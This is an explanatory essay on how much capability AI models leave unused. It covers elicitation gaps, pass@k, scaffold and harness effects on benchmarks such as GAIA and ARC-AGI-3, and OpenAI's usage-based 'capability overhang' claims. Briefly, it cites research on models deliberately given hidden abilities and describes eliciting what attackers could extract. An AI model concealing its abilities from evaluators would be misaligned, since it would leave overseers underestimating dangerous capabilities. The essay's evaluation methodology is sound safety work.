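# Do AI systems leave much of their capability unused, and how can it be measured?

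## What unused capability means and how it is put into numbers

Unused capability is the difference between what an AI system does in ordinary testing or use and what it could do under better conditions. Government evaluators look for it because a test that misses a dangerous ability makes a system seem safer than it is. AI companies talk about it because they think people get less out of their products than they could. Critics doubt that there is much of it, and some doubt that it is a quantity at all. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "unused" to mean at least four different things, and part because they cite percentages that look alike but have different denominators.

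### Models and tests

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text and then produces text one short piece (a token) at a time. Its parameters are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these numbers in stages. The first stage, pre-training, takes the most computing. The model learns to predict text, and the result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been trained to answer questions, reason or act. The later stages are called post-training and include fine-tuning, in which the model learns from chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

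Inference compute is the computing a trained model uses to respond to a prompt. The amount varies a great deal, since a model may answer at once or first write out thousands of tokens of reasoning. Developers build a scaffold (some sources call it a harness) around the model, which is a program that gives it tasks, tools, memory and feedback. With a scaffold, a model can run the code it has written, read the error message and try again.

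A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. A verifier, which can be a person, program or model, decides which answers are correct. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A benchmark score fits that definition well because it describes how a model performs with a particular prompt, scaffold and amount of inference compute.

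Elicitation means finding conditions that bring out more of a model's capability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, lists techniques such as better prompts, outside tools, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another.

### Four things that can go unused

Taken most literally, unused capability means that some of a model's parameters contribute little, or that some of the computation it spends on a task adds nothing to the answer. This may interest an engineer who wants a cheaper model, but it isn't evidence that the model could score higher, because a model with useless parameters may already be doing everything it can. A clumsy prompt can also make a model do badly even when none of its parameters or computation is wasted.

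Evaluators usually use "unused capability" to mean ability that a model has but a test failed to bring out. If the test failed because the tester's elicitation was weak, the lost performance is called an elicitation gap. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap under study. Training so few parameters is unlikely to teach a model a whole skill, which suggests that the model already had much of it.

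Some ability appears only when someone combines attempts or models. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of interfaces for debugging software, measures this as the chance that at least one of several different agents (models that act through a scaffold) solves a task when each gets one run. If one agent succeeds 30% of the time and another 40%, and their runs are independent, at least one of them succeeds 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% of the time. Only the pair has this 58% ability, and only if someone can tell which answer is right. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a stronger model builds and refines a scaffold for a weaker one. If the weaker model then scores higher, some of the credit belongs to the stronger model.

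Finally, people and organisations may not use abilities that current systems already have, a gap called the capability overhang. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* reports that the typical "power user", at the 95th percentile, uses seven times more "thinking capabilities" than the median user on the same paid plan. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) explains that "thinking capabilities" reflect the volume of reasoning tokens, so the ratio compares amounts of use. It does not mean that the median user gets a seventh of what the model could give, because some requests, such as one for a dinner recipe, need few reasoning tokens.

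Evidence of overhang in one of these senses is seldom evidence of it in another. For example, a firm that teaches its staff to use a chatbot well may eliminate much of its own overhang without changing the model's test scores.

### Capability headroom

Capability headroom is the best score that a model reaches over a stated set of procedures within a stated budget, minus its score under a stated standard procedure. In symbols:

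headroom = max S(q) − S(q₀)

Here S is the score on the stated tasks, q₀ is the standard procedure, and q ranges over every procedure in the set that stays within the budget. A procedure covers the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among answers. It may also include further training, if the set allows it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) says any report of a score should include the same kind of detail: how the tester allocates the budget, how the procedure combines answers, when it stops, and whether it uses a verifier.

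Estimates of unused capability need to state the model, the task and the token budgets compared, because the result depends on each. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models much larger token budgets than usual, summaries of their earlier work when it grew too long, and up to 999 submissions per run. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, increasing the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the score by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, going from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 points. The difference comes partly from the tasks and partly from the starting budgets, which were already generous for software. The usual 1 million tokens for FrontierMath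 is also ten times an earlier standard of 100,000, so a tester who started from the older figure would measure a different amount of unused capability.

The set of procedures matters too. On Humanity's Last Exam, which collects expert questions from many fields, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the models were told after each submission whether it was correct, and by 8.3 points when they were not. Starace (2026) found in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that changing only the scaffold shifted one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

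The choice of standard procedure also changes the measured headroom. On SWE-Bench Pro, headroom is 0.3 points above the usual budget, but 14.4 points when measured from a model's first submission to the best result over all its submissions. Both figures come from the same experiment, so quoting either without its baseline would mislead.

### Why the best measured score is a lower bound

Nobody can try every prompt, scaffold and budget, so the best score found so far is a lower bound on what the model can do. Testing another procedure can raise the best score but cannot lower it, because the old best procedure is still available. The same holds for a larger budget, which still allows every run that fit within the smaller one.

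McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques, so they describe their results as a lower bound. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, calls its results "a reasonable lower bound" because the team had put limited effort into elicitation. A score may also stop rising because of a time limit, a cap on the number of steps, or a scaffold that handles long histories badly, rather than because the model has reached its limit.

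This floor is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. The argument above concerns a model's true success rate under each procedure, but a benchmark estimates that rate from a limited number of tasks. If a tester tries fifty prompts on the same hundred questions and reports the best result, luck has probably raised that score, and only a fresh set of questions will show by how much. Leaked questions are a bigger problem, because a model that saw the test questions in training can score well on them without having the ability they are supposed to measure.

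Experiments of this kind do not provide an upper bound on a model's capability. Every test has a benchmark ceiling, the highest score it can meaningfully record. Faulty questions can keep that ceiling below 100%. The ceiling is a limit of the test, and the model may be able to do more than the test can measure.

### One gain, several percentages

Suppose a model scores 60% under the standard procedure and 90% under the best known procedure. The headroom is 30 percentage points. Errors fall by 75%, from 40% to 10%. The standard procedure also already showed two thirds of the reachable score, since 60 is two thirds of 90. All of these figures are correct, so a writer can make the unused part look large by citing the 75% cut in errors, or small by citing the two thirds that was visible from the start.

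Two further cases show why nobody should swap one figure for another.

| Standard score → best score | Gain in points | Ratio of scores | Cut in errors | Share of best score already shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 90% | 30 | 1.50× | 75% | 67% |
| 10% → 15% | 5 | 1.50× | 6% | 67% |
| 90% → 97.5% | 7.5 | 1.08× | 75% | 92% |

The first two rows have the same ratio of scores, although one model gained 30 points and the other 5. The first and last rows have the same cut in errors. The measures also disagree on real data. McFadyen and colleagues compared first submissions with the best result over all submissions and found gains of 14.2 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Expressed as multipliers, these nearly equal gains are 1.40× and 1.27×, because the models started from a lower score on HealthBench.

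The "share already shown" has its own weakness, because its denominator is only the best score so far. If another team reaches 96%, the share in the 60% example drops from 67% to 62.5%, although nobody has changed the model or rerun the standard test. A gap of a third of the best score also doesn't mean that a third of the model's ability is unused, since the thirty points between 60 and 90 may contain much harder problems than the first sixty.

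*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI, illustrates how shortcomings in a test could compound. Nine settings that each retain 95% of a model's performance would together leave 63%, and nine at 90% would leave 39%. Using factors drawn from public comparisons, Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that about 12% of what a leading system could show would remain. They note that treating the settings as independent is a simplification, since they interact and can make up for one another, and that four of the factors also involve a switch to a different model. The 12% figure therefore doesn't mean that 88% of a given model's ability goes unused.

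The AI Security Institute measures the gains from elicitation in another unit, training compute, and says they are comparable to using five to twenty times more of it. Converting that into points on a particular test requires knowing how much the test score rises with training compute.

### Counting repeated attempts

One widening of the procedure is so common that it has its own measure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces it to the paper by Chen and colleagues on Codex, a model that writes code. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

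pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt (p = 0.05), the chance that it fails all 20 attempts (k = 20) is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so its pass@20 is about 64%. Pass@k counts the task as solved if at least one attempt is correct, even if nobody could tell which one.

The p in the formula applies to a single task, so a benchmark average is not enough to calculate pass@20. If a model that averages 5% has a 5% chance on every task, its pass@20 is 64%, a gain of 59 points from repeated attempts. If it instead always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, its pass@20 is still 5%.

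Testers do not know p and have to estimate it. Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives a biased result, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show. The curve of pass@k flattens as p rises, so an estimate of p that is too low pulls the result down further than an equally large error upwards lifts it. Chen and colleagues' remedy is to run n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

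estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 40 attempts and k = 20, the estimator gives 1 − (20 × 19)/(40 × 39), or about 76%, compared with 64% from the simple formula with p = 0.05. The estimator requires at least k attempts, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate is possible with fewer. The attempts must also be independent draws from the same model on the same prompt, which they are not if the model is told whether its last answer was correct before it tries again.

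### Four views of the reserve

Evaluators such as the AI Security Institute say that a model tested without careful elicitation may be able to do much more than it has shown. Some companies attribute unused capability to how people use AI. For example, in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne of OpenAI writes that many countries do not yet use AI's full potential. Sceptics say that test scores already overstate what systems do in real work, a shortfall that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Others deny that there is a fixed reserve of capability from which to calculate a percentage. They can cite Gringras and Salahshoor, who observe that a claim about capability that omits the test conditions is really a claim about a test configuration.

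## The view that standard tests leave much ability unshown

Solving a task shows that a model can do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the fault may lie with the model, the prompt, a missing tool or a bug in the program that ran the test. Evaluators who expect to find unshown ability therefore argue that a low score may reflect the tester's effort as much as the model's ability.

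Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced AI models, calls the problem the "evals gap". As Gringras and Salahshoor summarise the argument, models that fail on a bare question with no tools often succeed under better conditions. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on models deliberately given hidden abilities, adds that people have sometimes drawn out an ability long after a model's release.

The argument matters most for dangerous abilities, because a developer who underestimates a model may release it without protections, and somebody else may later find the prompt or tool that the developer's tests lacked. The AI Security Institute therefore wants to know what skilled or malicious users could get a model to do. It also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different technical ability, expertise and computing power. This sensibly limits the search, since testers can focus on what a realistic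 attacker has the skill and resources to do instead of trying everything imaginable.

### How testers bring out more

METR and the AI Security Institute have both published guidance on elicitation. Elicitation usually starts with the prompt, because changing it takes almost no effort. A tester might tell the model what form the answer must take, or ask it to break the problem into parts and reason through them. But if the tester writes hints about a particular task into the prompt, the answer partly reflects the tester's knowledge and is weaker evidence of the model's ability.

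Giving a model tools can also reveal more of its ability. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI companies, suggests that testers often enable a web browser and a code interpreter, and add other tools to suit the field. A model that makes mistakes when it multiplies large numbers without tools can write a line of code and get the right product. The score then measures the model and the tool together, which is what a tester wants to know if attackers also have the tool.

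The scaffold controls how a model works through a task, for example whether it must write a plan before it acts. Companies often keep their best scaffolds private, so outsiders can't tell whether a company tested its own model well. To check this, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes running the same model with the strongest relevant open-source scaffold, or on a benchmark where others have published results, and comparing the results. It also recommends allowing many attempts where an attacker would have them.

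The tester then reads the transcripts, which are the full records of the runs, and looks for spurious failures, meaning failures that have little to do with the ability under test. For example, the model may submit the right answer in the wrong format, or a tool may crash halfway through. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 tasks and the transcripts show that a broken tool ended 15 of those runs. Repairing the tool may add fewer than 15 points, because the model might have failed some of those tasks anyway. The tester has to run them again to find out.

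A tester who reads only the failures will correct only the errors that lower the score. Successes can also be spurious, if the model guessed the answer or found it on a web page it was not supposed to see, so a fair procedure checks both equally carefully.

The most expensive step is fine-tuning on tasks similar to those in the test. It can teach a model to use an unfamiliar tool or stop it from refusing to answer. But it can also teach the skill being tested, in which case the higher score doesn't show what the original model could do. To guard against some of these errors, researchers following the AI Security Institute's protocol fix a baseline, run a small pilot, keep test material out of the training data, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

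### Measuring the gains in training compute

A better prompt might add ten points on a mathematics test, and a browser might add twenty on a test of research skills, but the two gains are hard to compare. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for measuring such enhancements, the compute-equivalent gain. The research note *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes it as the multiplier on training compute that would produce an equivalent improvement.

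Let P(C) be the score of a plain model trained with an amount of computing C, and let P* be the score of that model after the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is the number g for which

P(g × C) = P*

Suppose scores on a benchmark rise by 4 points each time developers double the training compute. An enhancement that adds 12 points then matches the gain from three doublings, so g = 2³ = 8. On a flatter part of the curve, where each doubling adds only 1 point, the same 12 points match the gain from twelve doublings, so g = 2¹² = 4,096.

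So the unit is useful for comparing enhancements on one benchmark, but a gain of 8× doesn't carry over to another benchmark or even to a different part of the same curve. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* states that it involves a good deal of guesswork and is meant as preparation for experiments. The AI Security Institute's range of five to twenty times is also best read as a rough guide to how much elicitation has helped in past cases.

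*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) separates results under low elicitation from results under high elicitation. According to Starace, the paper reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation. The benchmark consists of real software problems, so the 29-point gap would matter to anyone judging what the model could do, although the result covers only one model on one benchmark.

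### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace's 2026 study is more controlled. He registered his predictions before collecting data, then ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He used the two easier of its three levels (53 questions at Level 1 and 86 at Level 2) and gave each model three attempts per question with each scaffold. The scores are averages over the attempts, not the best of three.

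The baseline scaffold, ReAct, has a model alternate between thinking and acting until it has an answer. The planner-actor-rater scaffold has the same model plan, carry out the plan with tools, then judge the result and either accept it or send it back. The planner-executor scaffold has the model write a complete plan without tools, then passes the plan to a fresh session to carry out.

The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. "Cleaned" means Starace removed runs flagged for a technical fault. The last column, recalculated from his published counts, compares only the two scaffolds with identical tools.

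| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, cleaned | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, cleaned | Level 2, cleaned, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The largest gap Starace reports is 28 points, for Opus at Level 2, which scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. The size of this gap depends on how one counts runs that ended because of a software error. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software library could not read, which ended the run. This happened in 43 of Opus's 258 runs with planner-actor-rater and 53 with planner-executor, but none with ReAct. If these runs count as failures, the best Opus score falls to 70% and the gap to 14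 points.

Neither way of handling the crashed runs is quite right. Counting a crash as a failure penalizes the model for a fault in the software around it. Dropping the crashed runs assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others, but their tasks may have been harder. Starace links the fault to runs whose history the program had already shortened, which suggests the tasks were long. If the crashed runs would have done no better than the rest, the gap is between 14 and 28 points. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and all the incomplete combinations involved Anthropic models.

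The difference in tools is a bigger problem for the 28-point gap. The two structured scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct kept its own tools, which included a different kind of web browser and no text editor. The comparison with ReAct therefore measures the combined effect of scaffold and tools. Opus scored 84% and 82% on the two scaffolds with identical tools, so its large gap could come mostly from the browser. Gemini's 11 points and Haiku's 26 are better evidence that the structure of a scaffold matters.

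Haiku's result also shows that a more structured scaffold does not always elicit more ability. At Level 1, Haiku answered 46% of questions with ReAct, the basic scaffold, and 23% with the more elaborate planner-executor. A tester who used only planner-executor would have missed half of what Haiku could do with ReAct.

Starace concludes that the elicitation gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, which is plausible because a capable model should be able to plan for itself. The cleaned Anthropic results fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gaps are 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. At Level 2 the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace rejects the prediction.

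The rejection of his prediction is weaker than it looks, because it depends heavily on a baseline that differed in two ways. With identical tools, the Level 2 gaps for the same three models are 26, 3 and 1, which is the pattern he predicted. GPT-5.5 also had the smallest gap at both levels in his original comparison. The recalculation doesn't show that the prediction was right, because it leaves out one of the three scaffolds and nobody knows how ReAct would have done with the better tools.

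Reasoning mode was off for every model. Starace had planned to use it, but in pilot runs its cost varied unpredictably between providers. A model that can't reason at length before answering may benefit more from a scaffold that makes it write a plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. The answers to the questions are public and may have been in some models' training data.

Capability headroom depends on a budget, but better elicitation was sometimes cheaper, so a tester could have spent more and measured less of a model's ability. At Level 2, Gemini with planner-executor had the highest accuracy, at 86%, and the lowest cost, at $0.23 per correct answer. Planner-executor averaged 6 tool calls per attempt at that level, compared with about 9 for planner-actor-rater and 22 for ReAct.

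### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The gap was even wider for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness, or scaffold, and 99.9% with another.

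The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes from one action to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the record grows too long, a process called compaction condenses it so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

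Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained about the older arrangement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and it changed both settings together, so its headline result doesn't show how much each contributed. But ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way.

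The size of Astra's gap depends on how much reasoning the tester asks for:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

With the Standard harness, reasoning effort made a large difference, though the model did better with no extra reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly mattered. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less (about $19,000) than the one that scored 62.7% (about $26,000).

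Astra scored 62.7% under the minimal conditions that ARC Prize applies to every model, so this is the figure to compare with other companies' results. ARC Prize also thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, so the restriction is part of the test. The 99.9% score, which Astra reached with memory features that OpenAI built for it, is more useful for judging what a customer or an attacker could get from the system.

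TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. These scores came from different harnesses. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. The harness supplies memory, but the model still has to work out the games. In OpenAI's July experiment, Sol had retained reasoning and compaction and reached 38.3%, though on a different set of games. If the harness accounted for most of Astra's score, Sol should have come much closer to it. The Standard harness seems to have held back an ability that is much stronger in Astra than in Sol.

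The purpose of the test determines whether the 37-point difference between Astra's best scores is an elicitation gap. ARC Prize withheld the memory features to keep the comparison fair. A safety evaluator who withheld them and then reported that the model could not solve the games would have made a mistake.

### How far published tests lag behind

Laboratories and government institutes can spend weeks on elicitation, but most academic researchers can't. Gringras and Salahshoor audited published research to see how this affects it. They searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the strongest model then available, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

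Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 ECI points. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers don't state a test date, so they generally assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that state a date and have usable scores, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The assumed delay matters because better models keep appearing, so the longer before publication researchers tested a model, the closer it was to the best available when they tested it. Gringras and Salahshoor tried other delays and got medians ranging from 14.84 points with no delay to 3.83 with a delay of a year. The result had the same direction with every delay they tried, but its size depended on the delay. The 3.52 figure may not apply to all papers either, since those that state a date may differ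 from the rest. In the full texts they examined, 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with only 5% of papers on coding.

Gringras and Salahshoor's term "publication elicitation gap" is confusing because the measure compares two different models. A researcher will still find a large gap after testing an old model as well as anyone could, and no gap after testing the newest model badly. The 10.45-point gap is therefore no evidence of how much ability the tested models had left to show.

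Their figures on disclosure are more relevant to that question. Of the 524 papers with full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had any. A missing detail doesn't prove that the test was poor, but without it readers can't tell whether the model or the settings caused a reported failure.

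The audit's illustration of compounding losses, which ends with about 12% of capability, tries to put a number on the combined effect. It starts from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified and multiplies by nine factors, one for each shortcoming in a test, to arrive at 9.9%. Four of the factors are these:

| Shortcoming | Fraction retained | Change of model mixed in |
|---|---|---|
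| No reasoning mode | 0.90 | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
| Lower-tier model | 0.88 | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Weaker scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| No tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

These four steps leave 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.53 × 0.69, or about 0.29, so they account for most of the fall. Across them, the example moves from Opus 4.6 to GPT-4o, a much older model from another company. The other five factors alone retain about 42%, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimated those by interpolating from the nearest public comparisons. Only the first three factors in the table come from direct measurements on this benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model. None of the nine factors cleanly measures how much one setting lowers the score of one model.

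Multiplication also assumes that each shortcoming removes the same fraction whatever else is wrong. Suppose a model can solve 100 tasks under good conditions, but loses 20 if it lacks only reasoning mode and 20 if it lacks only a planning scaffold. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 predicts that it will solve 64 tasks without either. If both losses fall on the same 20 tasks, it may solve 80. If each feature compensates when the other is missing, it may solve far fewer than 64. Only a test with both features missing would show the actual number.

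### Where the scaffold made little difference

Some comparisons have found much smaller effects. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Critics suspected that METR was underestimating models by using its own scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither product appeared to do better than METR's default scaffold.

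This is good evidence against the idea that a more polished scaffold always uncovers more ability. But it covers only two models and one kind of work, and it compares one carefully built scaffold with another. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its earlier time-horizon study. The result doesn't show how the same models would have done with a careless setup.

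Starace also describes two larger studies with reassuring findings. Ndzomga (2026) compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made exact scores hard to predict, but the ranking of the models stayed stable. Gringras (2026) studied 62,808 test cases and found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same. That result is about how safely models behave, so it may not apply to what they are able to do.

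A stable order is more useful for choosing between models than for applying a safety threshold, where the question is whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing. The order isn't perfectly stable in Starace's own data either. At Level 2, GPT-5.5 scored 76% to Gemini's 69% with ReAct, but 82% to Gemini's 86% with planner-executor, although on 86 questions differences of this size could be partly luck.

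The large and small effects may have a common explanation. OpenAI says that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation, and that ChatGPT and Codex do the same. A harness that discards the reasoning runs the model under conditions its training did little to prepare it for, and the score falls steeply. Two scaffolds that both let the model work as it did in training may differ very little, however much engineering went into one of them. If so, testers gain more by removing obstacles than by adding structure.

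If this view is right, the gap should also be smallest on tasks such as coding, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models heavily. Messier work that can't be checked automatically leaves more room for unshown ability, but it is also harder to score, so a gap there is harder to prove. As an easy first check, an evaluator can run the benchmark again with at least one other scaffold, as Starace recommends, and see whether the score changes.

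## The view that people leave most of the ability unused

Better elicitation shows evaluators what a model can do, but few people use a model the way an evaluator does. OpenAI argues that typical users get far less from its models than they could, and that the gap widens as AI moves from chat to longer, more complicated work. Its evidence is mostly about how much people use ChatGPT. To find out how much more users could gain, researchers have to look at profits, finished products and experiments.

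### How OpenAI measures the overhang

In its January 2026 report, OpenAI measures "thinking capabilities" by counting reasoning tokens. Models usually write more of these for harder questions, so OpenAI treats a high count as a sign that someone is giving the model harder work.

The power users and median users in the sevenfold comparison all subscribe to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan that gives them the same access to reasoning models and tools. The gap per message was almost threefold. If the same people are near the top on both measures, they also send more than twice as many messages as the median user (7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3), so a good part of the sevenfold gap comes from using ChatGPT more often.

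OpenAI considers the estimate conservative because it leaves out the most advanced users, such as those on the more expensive Pro plan. Its average employee uses 15 times as much as the median Plus subscriber, but a few very heavy users can raise an average far above the median.

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that Plus subscribers in the leading ones use three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages, and Osborne concludes that income alone doesn't explain the gap. The comparison is weak evidence about whole countries because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the $20 subscription is a larger share of income in a poorer country, so subscribers there may be unusually keen users. OpenAI also lists each country's mix of industries as a possible cause. A country with many programmers will use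 more reasoning tokens than one with many farmers, even if both groups use AI as well as they can.

Some of OpenAI's other figures are closer to the usual meaning of "unused". Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% have never tried data analysis, 14% have never used reasoning and 12% have never used search. Some of them may not need these tools, but it is hard for them to know that without having tried them.

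### Why heavier use is a poor measure of idle ability

The ratio of a power user's reasoning tokens to the median subscriber's describes how unevenly people use ChatGPT, and would do so even if everyone used it perfectly. Suppose the median subscriber uses 1,000 reasoning tokens a day and the power user 7,000, a ratio of seven. If both give the model twice as much useful work, the ratio is still seven, although both now leave less of its ability unused. If only the power user doubles their use, and wastes the extra tokens, the ratio rises to fourteen though nobody benefits.

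Token use can also fall while results improve, as happened when OpenAI changed the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A user who made a similar improvement would look like a lighter user by OpenAI's measure.

OpenAI calls its measure "an imperfect proxy" because it doesn't capture the most that the tools can do. As evidence of what they can do, OpenAI points to benchmarks such as GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, on which it says leading models reach the level of industry experts about 70% of the time. But it doesn't compare this result with how people in those occupations use ChatGPT. To estimate the share of ability that goes unused, someone would have to score people's work on a sample of their real tasks as they do it now, and again when they use the same model in the best known way.

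OpenAI's closest evidence of a benefit is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of ChatGPT's advanced features reported saving more time. The features may have saved them time, or people whose work suits AI may both use more features and save more time.

### Mollick's evidence from his own projects

Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton business school, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in September 2026 that people are barely using the abilities of existing models and often don't understand them well. He thinks GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 can reliably do work that would take a person weeks, if someone guides them properly and gives them a suitable harness. His argument doesn't use OpenAI's usage data.

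In one example, Mollick gave Astra a copy of his forthcoming book and asked for a trailer from the perspective of an AI. Without clear instructions, the model wrote a script, built an animated scene in Blender, a sophisticated 3D modelling program, and added voices, music and sound effects. The film took 45 minutes to make. Mollick experiments with AI constantly, yet he hadn't known that Astra could operate Blender.

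The trailer is good evidence that even an expert can overlook a useful ability, but much weaker evidence of how much ability goes unused. Mollick chose the projects, and a few successes don't show how often such attempts fail or how many people need to make film trailers. He doesn't work for an AI company, but he was promoting a book about working with AI.

Mollick's explanation for the overhang also complicates OpenAI's. He says people get more from AI when they bring deep knowledge of a subject, broad general knowledge, taste, and a willingness to experiment. He rejected the first joke in the trailer, for example, and noticed that the film was more ominous than his book. If good results depend on judgements like these, some of the ability comes from the person and the model together, and a user without the expertise can't get it by sending more prompts.

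### Does light use point to a weak product?

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), suspects that OpenAI talks about a capability gap to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit (a product that meets a need many people have). ChatGPT has 800 to 900 million weekly users, but Evans notes that only 5% of them pay and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. OpenAI's sevenfold figure therefore comes from the paying minority.

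Evans overstates one of these numbers. He says that 80% of users open ChatGPT at most a couple of times a week, but someone who sent 900 messages in a year could have sent more than three every working day. His main point doesn't depend on the exact frequency, though. If a person can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, a better model may not change that. They may not know what to type into an empty box, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for their work.

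There could still be an overhang, because a model can have a useful ability that no existing product delivers well. But the remedy depends on why the ability goes unused. OpenAI recommends wider access, training and deeper use of its tools, which would help if people lack skill. If the chatbot is the problem, someone has to invent a better product, and Evans sees no particular reason why that should be OpenAI.

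OpenAI has a commercial interest in the view that people leave much of AI's ability unused. Its report promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme through which governments bring its products into schools and public services. Heavier use on a flat-rate plan costs OpenAI more in computing, but a person who depends on ChatGPT is more likely to keep paying for it.

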